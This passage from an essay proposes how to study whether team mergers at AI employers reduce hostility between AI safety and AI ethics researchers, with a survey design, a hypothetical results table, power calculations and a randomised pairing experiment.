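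For example, a safety researcher at an AI laboratory who has long been interested in ethics will have lunch with ethicists more often and think better of them in every survey. Analysts using the usual model can mistake that stable interest for an effect of the lunches. With a stricter model, they can test whether the researcher becomes warmer than usual toward ethicists after having more contact with them than usual.

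A reorganisation helps because it changes how much contact people have whether they want it or not. It is probably too late to use Google's 2026 transfer, but AI employers reorganise so often that researchers could prepare for the next case:

1. A university team recruits safety and ethics researchers at eight or ten employers and surveys them every six months, before anyone announces a change.
2. When an employer merges or separates two teams, their members become the affected group. The comparison group consists of people in similar jobs whose teams stay as they were, some at the same employer and some elsewhere.
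3. The surveys continue for two years and include people who resign, because the angriest may leave first.
4. The team registers its main questions and analysis in advance, and employers see only combined results that cannot identify anyone.

The survey should ask separately about colleagues from the other community and about that community as a whole, since working together may reduce hostility towards one but not the other. It should also ask how likely each person thinks a catastrophe is and how they view present harms, so that a fall in hostility is not mistaken for agreement. To test understanding, participants could summarise the other side's case and have members of that side grade the summary. A choice with real consequences would help to identify people who are merely being polite. For example, each participant could divide a real £500 research donation between a project from their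 own field and one from the other.

Suppose a merger produced these results after a year:

| Measure | Merged teams | Comparison group | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards colleagues from the other community (0–100) | 50 to 62 | 50 to 54 | +8 |
| Warmth towards the other community as a whole (0–100) | 42 to 46 | 43 to 46 | +1 |
| Would object in a meeting to the other team's plan | 60% to 50% | 60% to 58% | −8 percentage points |

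The merger accounts for only eight of the 12 points gained among colleagues, since the comparison group also became warmer, perhaps because the public debate had calmed down. The merger barely improved the other community's general reputation. People also became less willing to object, perhaps because they had fewer objections or because they no longer wanted to upset a friend. Interviews could help distinguish these explanations.

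The main obstacle is that there are too few researchers. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting Lowe's average effect of 0.08 standard deviations, a simple comparison needs about 2,450 people in each group. If answers to the first survey have a correlation of 0.7 with later answers, the number falls to about 1,250. Google's whole responsibility unit had about 90 people. With 100 in each group and the same correlation, the study could reliably detect an effect of about 0.28 standard deviations, or nearly six points on a scale like the one above. It could find a large change in how colleagues regard each other, but would probably miss a typical change in how they regard the other field. Colleagues also experience the same events, such as layoffs or a new director, so studying one merger provides less information than studying the same number of people from separate workplaces. Pooling several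 reorganisations would help with both problems.

The university team could also run a cheap randomised experiment with the same panel of researchers. It could pair some safety researchers with ethics researchers, and pair others with someone from their own field, for an hour's video call about a shared problem, such as how to tell whether a test measures what it should. A random half of the mixed pairs could begin by explaining which community they belong to and what they think that community gets wrong. This would directly test whether it is better to keep the labels or drop them, without waiting for an employer to reorganise.
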